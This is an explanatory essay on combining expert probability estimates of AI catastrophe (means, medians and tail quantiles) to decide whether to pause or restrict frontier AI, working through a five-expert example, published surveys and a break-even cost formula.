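# Means, tail quantiles and expert disagreement in decisions to restrict frontier AI

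## The decision, the estimates and a worked case

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and a restriction is any measure that halts, delays or limits their training or release. The most familiar kind is a pause, which stops work temporarily. People who favour restrictions usually point to the chance that continued development ends in catastrophe, which in this debate means human extinction or another permanent disaster, such as humanity losing control over its future. There are no past cases from which to measure that chance, so governments and companies have to rely on expert judgement.

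*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, also a computer scientist, believes it is effectively zero. Anyone who wants to act on such estimates has to combine them first, and the choice of method can determine the decision. Suppose five experts put the chance at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Their median is 2% and their mean is 10.5%. If a pause is justified at a risk of 10% but not at 2%, the same five estimates support a pause when we use the mean but not when we use the median. Real surveys have a similar gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers who answered a 2023 question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

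The gap matters because reasoning about a pause usually involves a threshold, and two summaries of one panel can easily fall on opposite sides of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and pausing becomes a state's best response in the model once the catastrophic risk passes a certain level. A single government weighing costs against benefits also has a threshold, the break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which a restriction's benefit equals its cost.

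### The five-expert case

The five estimates above come from an invented case, small enough to work through by hand. Each expert gives a single probability of catastrophe if development continues without the restriction. The decision-maker has no reason to trust one expert more than another, so each gets a weight of one fifth. A catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units, in whatever measure the decision-maker uses to combine lives, money and lost opportunities. The restriction cuts the risk by one fifth, whichever expert is right, so 40% would become 32% and 2% would become 1.6%. The restriction itself causes a loss of 10 units, or 30 on a pessimistic view.

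| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Experts' estimates of the catastrophe probability | 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 40% |
| Weight on each expert | one fifth |
| Mean | 10.5% |
| Median | 2% |
| 80th percentile | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 40% |
| Loss in a catastrophe | 1,000 units |
| Effect of the restriction | cuts the risk by one fifth |
| Cost of the restriction | 10 units (pessimistic view: 30) |

All of these numbers are illustrative. The five estimates do not come from a survey, and nobody has shown that a pause would remove a fifth of the risk or that a catastrophe would do a hundred times as much harm as a pause. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, a much smaller ratio than the one between Yampolskiy's estimate and LeCun's.

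A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. When events repeat, as with dice rolls or car accidents, people can read it as a long-run frequency. An AI catastrophe has no long-run frequency, so here a probability has to express a degree of belief. An expert who says 2% is about as confident that a catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the one marked ball at random from an urn of fifty.

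The five estimates add up to 52.6%, so their equally weighted mean is 10.52%. The 40% estimate contributes 8 percentage points of that, and without it the mean of the remaining four would be just over 3%. The median is the middle estimate, 2%, and does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. If the most worried expert moved from 40% to 90%, the mean would roughly double, to 20.5%, and the median would stay the same.

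A quantile generalises the median. It is the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies, so the median is the 0.5 quantile and the 95th percentile is the 0.95 quantile. Older risk analysis calls it a fractile. With only five estimates, the table uses the lowest one that covers the stated share of the weight. Four of the five experts say 10% or less, so the 80th percentile is 10%, and every percentile from the 81st to the 99th, including the 95th, is 40%. Many spreadsheet programs interpolate between neighbouring values and would give 16% for the 80th percentile and 34% for the 95th. A rule that requires a government to act on a high percentile therefore needs to specify how to compute it, at least when the panel is this small.

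### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Each of the five numbers is a probability, and the decision-maker does not know which to believe. Risk analysts distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, define aleatory uncertainty as randomness that persists even under complete information, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, which better data, better models or further research can reduce.

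Floods show the difference. A hydrologist draws a frequency curve, which gives the yearly chance that a river reaches each height, and puts error bounds around it. In the National Academies' *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000), the curve represents natural variability and the bounds represent what hydrologists do not know about the curve. Another fifty years of records would tend to narrow the bounds but would not make flooding any less random.

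The two layers are less obvious for a catastrophe that happens once or never. One workable reading is that the experts hold different theories, for example about how hard it is to control a very capable system or how well institutions would cope. Someone who knew which theory was right would still not know whether the catastrophe would happen, because that also depends on accidents and timing. On this reading, 0.1% and 40% are the probabilities of catastrophe under two of the theories, and the weights of one fifth express ignorance about which theory is right. Such a set of weights over the possible values of the catastrophe probability is an uncertainty distribution.

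Uncertainty about advanced AI probably comes mostly from lack of knowledge. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe it as largely epistemic and attribute it to missing historical data, outside researchers' poor access to the models, and a training process that leaves even developers without a blueprint of what they have built. They expect it to last as long as developers build AI in the present way. Research can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, but a government deciding about a pause this year may have to decide with most of it still in place.

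The five-expert case assumes that the experts' numbers are meaningful. A more radical position is that all five are false precision, so choosing between their mean and median does not help. This position places AI catastrophe under what Kutej and Rass call ignorance, where nobody can specify a meaningful probability distribution or even a plausible range. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) likewise gives probabilistic methods a smaller role under what it calls deep uncertainty. It recommends scenario analysis, sometimes together with a search for options whose results are acceptable across many scenarios, including bad ones.

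### What "the tail" refers to

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where values are extreme and usually rare. In arguments about AI risk, "tail" refers to at least three different things, and people switch between them without noticing.

"Tail" sometimes refers to very large losses. Touzet and colleagues use "tail risk" to mean severe, low-probability outcomes. An AI catastrophe is by nature in the tail of losses, and the loss of 1,000 units in the five-expert case represents one.

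The word can also refer to high possible values of the catastrophe probability. These values form the upper end of the uncertainty distribution, and a tail quantile such as the 95th percentile is one of them. How uncertain the probability is has no fixed relation to the size of the loss. If a lottery organiser sells a ticket with a one in a thousand chance of winning a ruinous prize, the organiser knows the chance of ruin exactly, though the loss would be extreme. A new kind of bicycle lock might have a failure rate anywhere between 1% and 60%, but the owner would lose at most a bicycle.

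Finally, people use "the tail" to mean the experts who give the highest numbers. The panel spread, which is the variation among the experts' single figures, depends on who was asked and what they said. An uncertainty distribution describes what the decision-maker should believe after hearing them. If five experts all answer 5%, but each privately thinks the truth could be anywhere from 0.1% to 40%, the panel spread is zero and the uncertainty is large. Conversely, if one expert answers 40% and the decision-maker finds the argument weak, the decision-maker's distribution may put very little weight on values that high.

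Whether to act on the mean or on a tail quantile is mainly a question of how to treat high possible values of the catastrophe probability. The size of the loss enters the calculation separately. The highest expert estimates often stand in for these high values because surveys tend to collect one number from each person without recording that person's uncertainty, so analysts have only the spread across the panel. The five-expert case makes this substitution explicit by treating the five answers as five equally weighted possibilities.

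The substitution has some basis. Kutej and Rass list diverging expert estimates among their examples of epistemic uncertainty, and if informed people disagree by a factor of 400, confidence in any one figure is hard to defend. But the spread also depends on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly adapted version of the 2023 question, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the researchers' 5% partly to the self-selected audience, the changed wording and the two years between the surveys. A panel drawn from that audience would have a very different 95th percentile from one drawn from a machine-learning conference, even with the same underlying evidence. Whether to pool such estimates into one distribution is a separate decision.

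### Paté-Cornell's levels

A decision-maker can choose between a mean and a tail quantile only if the analysis contains both, and many analyses do not. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels, numbered 0 to 5, at which analysts treat uncertainty. The five-expert case looks different at each level.

At level 0, the analyst only identifies the hazard, which is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. That is enough when precaution imposes little burden or when the policy is to accept no risk of this kind, but it doesn't help decide whether a pause is worth 10 units.

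Level 1 is the worst case. The analyst combines the most unfavourable assumptions and reports the largest possible loss, here 1,000 units, without any probability. An expert who gives a probability of 0.1% and one who gives 40% would therefore report the same loss. The worst case is also hard to define, because an analyst can nearly always imagine a worse one.

Engineers mostly work at level 2, with plausible upper bounds, meaning the worst conditions that one can reasonably expect. A fire engineer designs a theatre for a severe fire, but not the most severe one conceivable. The closest equivalent in the five-expert case is to plan on 40%. Touzet and colleagues, who restate the levels for AI, define level 2 more narrowly, as the maximum damage to the groups most likely to suffer it. Upper bounds cause trouble when hazards compete for limited money. Suppose that one hazard has an upper bound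 of 40% and a mean of 10.5%, and another of equal severity has an upper bound of 30% and a mean of 20%. The first ranks as worse by upper bound, even though the second has the higher mean. Paté-Cornell (2002) returned to this problem in *Risk and Uncertainty Analysis in Government Safety Decisions*, examining how different degrees of conservatism change the ranking of safety measures.

Level 3 replaces the bound with a best estimate, a single central value that may be the mean, the median or the mode (the most frequent value). This is common in cost-benefit analysis. In the five-expert case, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.5%, and there is no mode because no two experts agree. Giving either figure as a "best estimate" without naming the statistic makes the choice between them for the reader.

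At level 4 the analyst plots the full probability distribution of losses as one risk curve, which shows the chance of losing at least any given amount. The curve combines randomness and lack of knowledge, and it gives enough information for many purposes. The five-expert case has only one possible loss, so its curve has a single step, which shows a 10.5% chance of losing 1,000 units. The height of the step is the mean of the five estimates, because combining the two kinds of uncertainty amounts to averaging over the experts. The curve doesn't show the individual estimates, such as the 0.1% and the 40%, and nobody could recover their median or 95th percentile from it.

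Level 5 separates the two kinds of uncertainty and yields a family of risk curves. Each curve shows the randomness that would remain if one set of assumptions were true, and the distance between curves shows how much the risk depends on the assumptions. An analyst can compute the family with a simulation that has two loops. The outer loop draws a value for everything the analyst does not know, and the inner loop runs chance events many times with those values fixed. Each pass of the outer loop adds a curve. In the five-expert case, the outer loop picks an expert, which gives five curves with steps at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The analyst can read the mean, the median and any quantile off these curves.

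Earthquake engineers have long worked with such families of curves. A fragility curve gives the chance that a structure suffers severe damage at each strength of ground motion. *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis of seismic fragility curves using kriging* (2022) describes it as, strictly speaking, a family of curves, because engineers have imperfect knowledge of the building and the soil beneath it. The paper's method produces quantile curves for this family. For AI, the curves would come mostly from people's judgments. In Touzet and colleagues' version of level 5, the distance between curves can represent the spread of expert opinion, which again stands in for uncertainty, and a wider spread means less confidence in the mean curve.

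A level 5 analysis is expensive, and Paté-Cornell's 1996 paper discusses when one is justified. The Institute of Medicine, writing for the US Environmental Protection Agency, bases the depth of analysis on factors such as whether there is an emergency, how far scientists disagree, how easily the agency could reverse the decision, and whether the harm is minor or fatal. A decision about pausing frontier AI involves deep disagreement and a harm that nobody could undo, which are reasons to use level 5, although a government that believed it had only weeks to act might have to use a lower level. Touzet and colleagues also want analyses of high-stakes AI decisions to aim for the upper levels. But even a level 5 analysis doesn't include a rule for choosing among the curves, which a decision-maker still needs when one curve gives 0.1% and another gives 40%.

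## What experts say the risk is

Since 2022, several research groups have asked experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and typical answers for this century range from about 0.1% to 25%. Part of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from differences in who answered, what the organisers counted as a catastrophe, the time horizon they asked about, and which statistic they reported.

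### The 2026 panel

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 selected experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also included members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions.

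The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates of the chance that a catastrophe caused by AI will kill over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Experts gave estimates under different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figures without assuming a scenario as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

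The difference between 10% and 2% does not necessarily measure the benefit of slowing AI down, because the scenarios specify how capable AI becomes but not why. Progress could be slow because the technical problems turn out to be hard, or because governments limit training while the underlying methods keep improving. The risks might be quite different in these two cases, but the experts gave one estimate for both.

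The Institute's summary of the wave reports medians but not quartiles, means or the number of people who answered each question. A reader can't tell from it whether a tenth of the experts said 50% or none did, and so can't use it to compare the mean with a tail quantile.

### How much depends on the definition

The same LEAP experts also forecast the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% by 2050, about thirty times the 2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

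Some of the most alarming figures of 2026 came from a study that used a definition closer to the smaller event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds where participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to September 2030. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A harm was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

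Assuming that organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave a mean probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The mean was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. The 21.5% is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for roughly the same period, but the two panels may not disagree much, because they
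 were estimating different outcomes. LEAP's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people. That is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and the Delphi definition can be met without any deaths. The University of Queensland (2026) announced the result as at least a 10% chance of the deaths, the financial losses or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights, and a reader who misses the "or" will mistake it for a forecast of mass death.

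The financial threshold is not very remote either. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. AI plays a part in only some of that crime, and the Delphi participants may have had single events in mind, but the comparison shows that ordinary crime could add up to a "catastrophic" loss.

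Saeri and colleagues have published the most detailed criticism of their own definition. They doubt that the different harms at each level are equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some participants concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as money. They raised the threshold for financial losses from the $10 billion used in a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. They caution that such small changes could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they call a descriptive reference level. Yet they argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That conclusion depends on the definition, since a regulator might tolerate a 10% chance of losing $100 billion but not a 10%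 chance of a million deaths.

The 18 results cannot be added together, because one disaster could count under several categories. The researchers did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe happens.

Vasco Grilo, an outside commenter on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary by one of the researchers, asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. He suggested that if they barely changed, experts might be attributing harms to AI because AI is now part of almost everything. LEAP's results partly answer this for a much larger catastrophe, because the survey also covered all causes. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

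Because of these differences, a decision-maker can't combine all the estimates into one distribution. In the five-expert case, every estimate refers to the same catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000 units. No single loss would apply to a distribution that mixed LEAP's 0.3% with the Delphi study's 21.5%. Even when one event includes another, the probability of one only limits the probability of the other. Sudden extinction can't be more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, but calculating either probability from the other requires further assumptions.

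### Earlier disagreement and what changed

The older Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same 10% threshold as LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for good written reasoning. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. The medians in the first two rows below come from a summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the Institute, and the others come from LEAP's ninth wave.

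| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (88 people) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 (30 people) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Saeri and colleagues quote the tournament's estimate as roughly 3%, which is the experts' median and leaves out the superforecasters.

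The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them study the question together for eight weeks. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave 0.10% and the median concerned participant 25%, a 250-fold difference. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, still more than a 160-fold difference.

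The 250-fold difference arises partly because the organisers chose participants who disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community referred the concerned participants, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%, counting outcomes such as a halved population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The groups therefore disagreed largely about how soon things could go wrong and whether the result would be as bad as extinction.

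Experts' estimates have changed less since the 2022 tournament than the survey questions have. LEAP's experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, close to the 0.35% given by the tournament's AI experts, and gave a lower probability for 2050 than the tournament's experts had. This is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the panels contained different people and the 2026 panel's 0.3% covered little more than four years, which makes it a higher yearly risk. The more important change is in the use of scenarios. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. LEAP included a similar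 condition in its main survey, so readers can see how far the estimated risk depends on AI progress.

Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher numbers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey in which the median was 10%, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. The median in the 2023 researcher survey was 5%. Both surveys asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, and people can survive disempowerment, so neither is comparable with LEAP's question, which counts only outcomes in which a tenth of humanity dies.

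The newest estimates come from AI models. In September 2026 the Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which several frontier models forecast catastrophic risks each week. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the models put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These limits are compatible with the LEAP experts' 0.3% and 2%, but they are not independent confirmation. Each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026), and those sources could easily include published expert forecasts.

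### What the answers leave out

Most of these studies collected a single probability of catastrophe from each person, so they show the spread across the panel but not how unsure each expert is. In the Delphi study, each participant distributed 100 points across levels of severity. Someone who put 20 points on "catastrophic" therefore also gave a single probability, 20%, without indicating whether it might really be 5% or 50%. The published mean for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the average answer, but it gives little information about the range of answers, so a regulator who took 26.4% for a high quantile of the risk would probably be using too low a number.

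Conditional questions show how much an expert's estimate could change, which a single probability does not. In the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the example of a sceptic who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some warning sign appearing by 2030 at 20%. The sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 3.37% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.41% if it did not. The weighted average of these is 1%, so the sceptic's original estimate is the mean of a small distribution. LEAP's scenarios allow a rougher version of this calculation for a panel. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and ignored everything between rapid and slow, could combine the medians of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow into a mean of 4% by 2100. This treats the two medians as if they came from one person, which they may not have.

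Reporting only the median leaves out the upper tail, even when the survey recorded it. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median 3% chance of extinction by 2100, but a quarter of them said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, includes these quartiles.

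Only 29 experts answered the extinction question, which is too few to estimate much further into the tail than the quartiles. The top 5% of the panel is one or two people. If the 29 were a random sample of a larger population of experts, there would be about a 23% chance (0.95^29) that it included nobody from the most worried 5% of that population. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, published estimates from seven of its members for disasters that directly kill more than a million people in a single year. In a panel of seven, every percentile above the 86th is one person's answer. The Delphi study had between 34 and 163 raters for each risk, so for some risks the 95th percentile also depends on about two people. A panel the size of LEAP would have about 17 people in its top 5% if everyone answered.

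A bigger panel does not remove selection effects. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Participants also rated only the risks they specialised in, which might especially concern them. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, gave a median estimate of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. Hadshar notes that nobody has established whether this skill correlates with accuracy over such long periods.

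A forecast of catastrophe usually includes a guess about policy. Some LEAP participants expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity, and the same survey included a question about when a major government would restrict an AI release. One reader of Hanania's article argued that some optimistic forecasts assume governments will ban or curb the technology. If so, a government that cites those forecasts as a reason not to restrict AI is relying on its own future restrictions. The five-expert case avoids this problem because its experts estimate the risk without the restriction.

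The Delphi study came closest to estimating the risk both with and without restrictions. The mean estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% when experts assumed "pragmatic mitigations". But the researchers deliberately described these measures only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and may not have included a pause.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

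Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, recently called a 10% risk "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy at all. They argue that a liberal state owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

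One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Human extinction through AI has no similar past events to count, and Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, as uninformative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory exists for AI takeover, although researchers have quantitative models of narrower risks such as cyberattacks. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the tournament's written explanations contain the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

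A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster can be trusted on rare events. To illustrate this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overestimates a one-in-a-million event. The overestimates affect only about 1% of the questions and change the score on each only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

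That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, so most of the random noise cancels out and about a hundred thousand questions are enough. If all the questions concern events with a probability below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough. No person is likely to answer even a thousand such questions carefully, but AI forecasters could. The larger difficulty is that a good record on rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to forecasts about AI.

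The essay also gives reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of their range. More precisely, according to a footnote, such rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their own uncertainty distribution, which is above the median when a few possible values are very high. A single answer may therefore already be a mean, and the median of a panel may be a median of individual means. This argument about scoring applies less directly to the 2022 tournament, which rewarded long-term forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts.

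Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good across the whole range of risk estimates, including the possibility that the risk is negligible. They repeated the argument in 2026 by reposting *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* on AI as Normal Technology, with an introduction calling current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to estimates of existential risk but not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

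A reader replied to the original essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. But continued development also imposes whatever risk there is on people who never agreed to it, so it's hard to see why only one side should have to justify its probabilities. The reply doesn't make the estimates more reliable, but it does undermine the argument that AI should not be restricted because they are unreliable.

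Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses. AIRO's models also forecast events such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people can observe and check, and which might help us understand larger risks. Asteroid researchers similarly reason from small impacts to large ones, but physics justifies their extrapolation. A run of AI accidents that each killed a thousand people would not by itself show how likely AI is to kill a billion.

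Others accept that the estimates are rough but say this matters little. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, because both are far too high. A reader of Hanania's article said much the same about 2% and 17%. They are right if a restriction is already worthwhile at the lower figure, which depends on its downsides and how much of the risk it removes.

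## Finding the risk level at which a restriction pays

A short formula gives the break-even risk of a restriction. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating what goes into it.

### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the restriction and L the loss if it happens, so that the expected loss is p × L. A restriction that removes a share r of the risk lowers the expected loss to p × (1 − r) × L, but adds a cost, C. It therefore saves p × r × L in expected losses, and it pays if

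p × r × L > C.

The break-even risk is therefore C/(rL).

In the five-expert case, the restriction removes one fifth of the risk and a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, so rL is 200. If the restriction costs 10 units, the break-even risk is 10/200, or 5%. At that level, the restriction would lower the risk from 5% to 4%, and one percentage point of 1,000 units is 10 units. On the pessimistic view that the restriction costs 30 units, the break-even risk is 15%. The experts' median of 2% is below both values, and their mean of 10.5% is between them. The choice between mean and median therefore changes the decision only at the lower cost.

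The saving depends on how many percentage points of risk the restriction removes, so a high risk alone does not justify one. A pause that leaves a 90% risk at 90% saves nothing. A cut from 3% to 1% would save 20 units in the five-expert case. If a restriction stopped careful developers while careless ones carried on, r could be negative, and no level of risk would justify the restriction.

The formula treats C as fixed, which is a simplification. Much of the cost of a pause comes from delaying benefits that arrive only if AI does not cause a catastrophe, so the expected cost falls as the risk rises. If the whole cost were of this kind, the two break-even values would be 4.8% and 13.4%. The simple formula is close enough for most purposes because the estimates of its inputs are rough.

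### What a restriction costs

A pause may do the most harm by delaying the benefits of advanced AI, especially in medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people now alive, all of whom will eventually die without some medical breakthrough, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is 97%. That requires success to make people's remaining lives about 33 times as long, since a 3% chance of 33 lifetimes averages out to about one lifetime. His more complicated models add factors such as the diminishing value of extra years.

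The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, whereas a pause gives up only what AI would have done during the pause. About 60 million people die each year, so about 300 million would die during a five-year pause. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, about 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. If only existing people matter and all their lives count equally, a pause that achieves this cut is worthwhile only if AI would have prevented fewer than about a quarter of those 300 million deaths. It might well have prevented fewer, because new treatments need trials and factories. Unless AI would also have stopped ageing, counting years of life instead of lives strengthens the case for a pause, because most people who die of disease are old.

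A country that pauses alone may also lose its lead over rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The country that pauses loses what its rival gains, but if everyone slows down equally, nobody's position changes. Gan (2026) similarly argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that some lab wins commercial leadership however fast they all go. A government should therefore use a higher C for pausing alone than for a pause that its rivals join.

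The difficulty of enforcement also counts against a restriction. Gan considers a rule that limits the share of computing power that labs spend on research into more capable models. Labs use the same chips to serve customers, so inspectors would have to find out how the chips were being used. A lab that secretly broke the rule would improve its chance of winning, even if all the others complied. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also conflict with competition law.

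### How much risk a restriction removes

A pause reduces risk mainly by giving safety researchers more time. Gan models this for a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a capable AI system in use creates some danger every month, and each increase in capability creates more. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds.

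In a slower takeoff, researchers know more by the time each capability level arrives, but people are also exposed to each level for longer. In Gan's model, slowing down therefore increases total risk if safety research achieves nothing. That possibility is a serious objection to long pauses. Safety researchers had few capable systems to study before large language models, and some critics think the mostly theoretical work of that period achieved little. If safety progress depends on access to stronger models, a pause that stops new ones might have a small r.

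Gan's results illustrate how widely r could vary. Gan assumes three labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe if all of them develop at full speed. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not estimates. The last two columns below apply the resulting values of r to the five-expert case.

| Restriction | Risk in Gan's scenario | Share removed (r) | Break-even risk, cost 10 | Break-even risk, cost 30 |
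|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | | | |
| One lab slows down alone | 57% | 24% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| All labs slow down, by at most 12 months | 47% | 37% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| All labs slow down, with no limit on delay | 6% | 92% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

The table uses the same cost in every row, which favours the unlimited slowdown because it is the longest. It stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69, delaying AI by more than four years. If costs rise in proportion to the delay, and 12 months cost 10 units, the unlimited slowdown would cost about 42 units and break even at a risk of 4.6%. The 12-month slowdown would then be worthwhile at a lower risk, even though it removes less than half as much risk. The values of r also depend on the initial risk. When Gan starts from 25% instead of 75%, the unlimited slowdown removes 85% of the risk instead of 92%.

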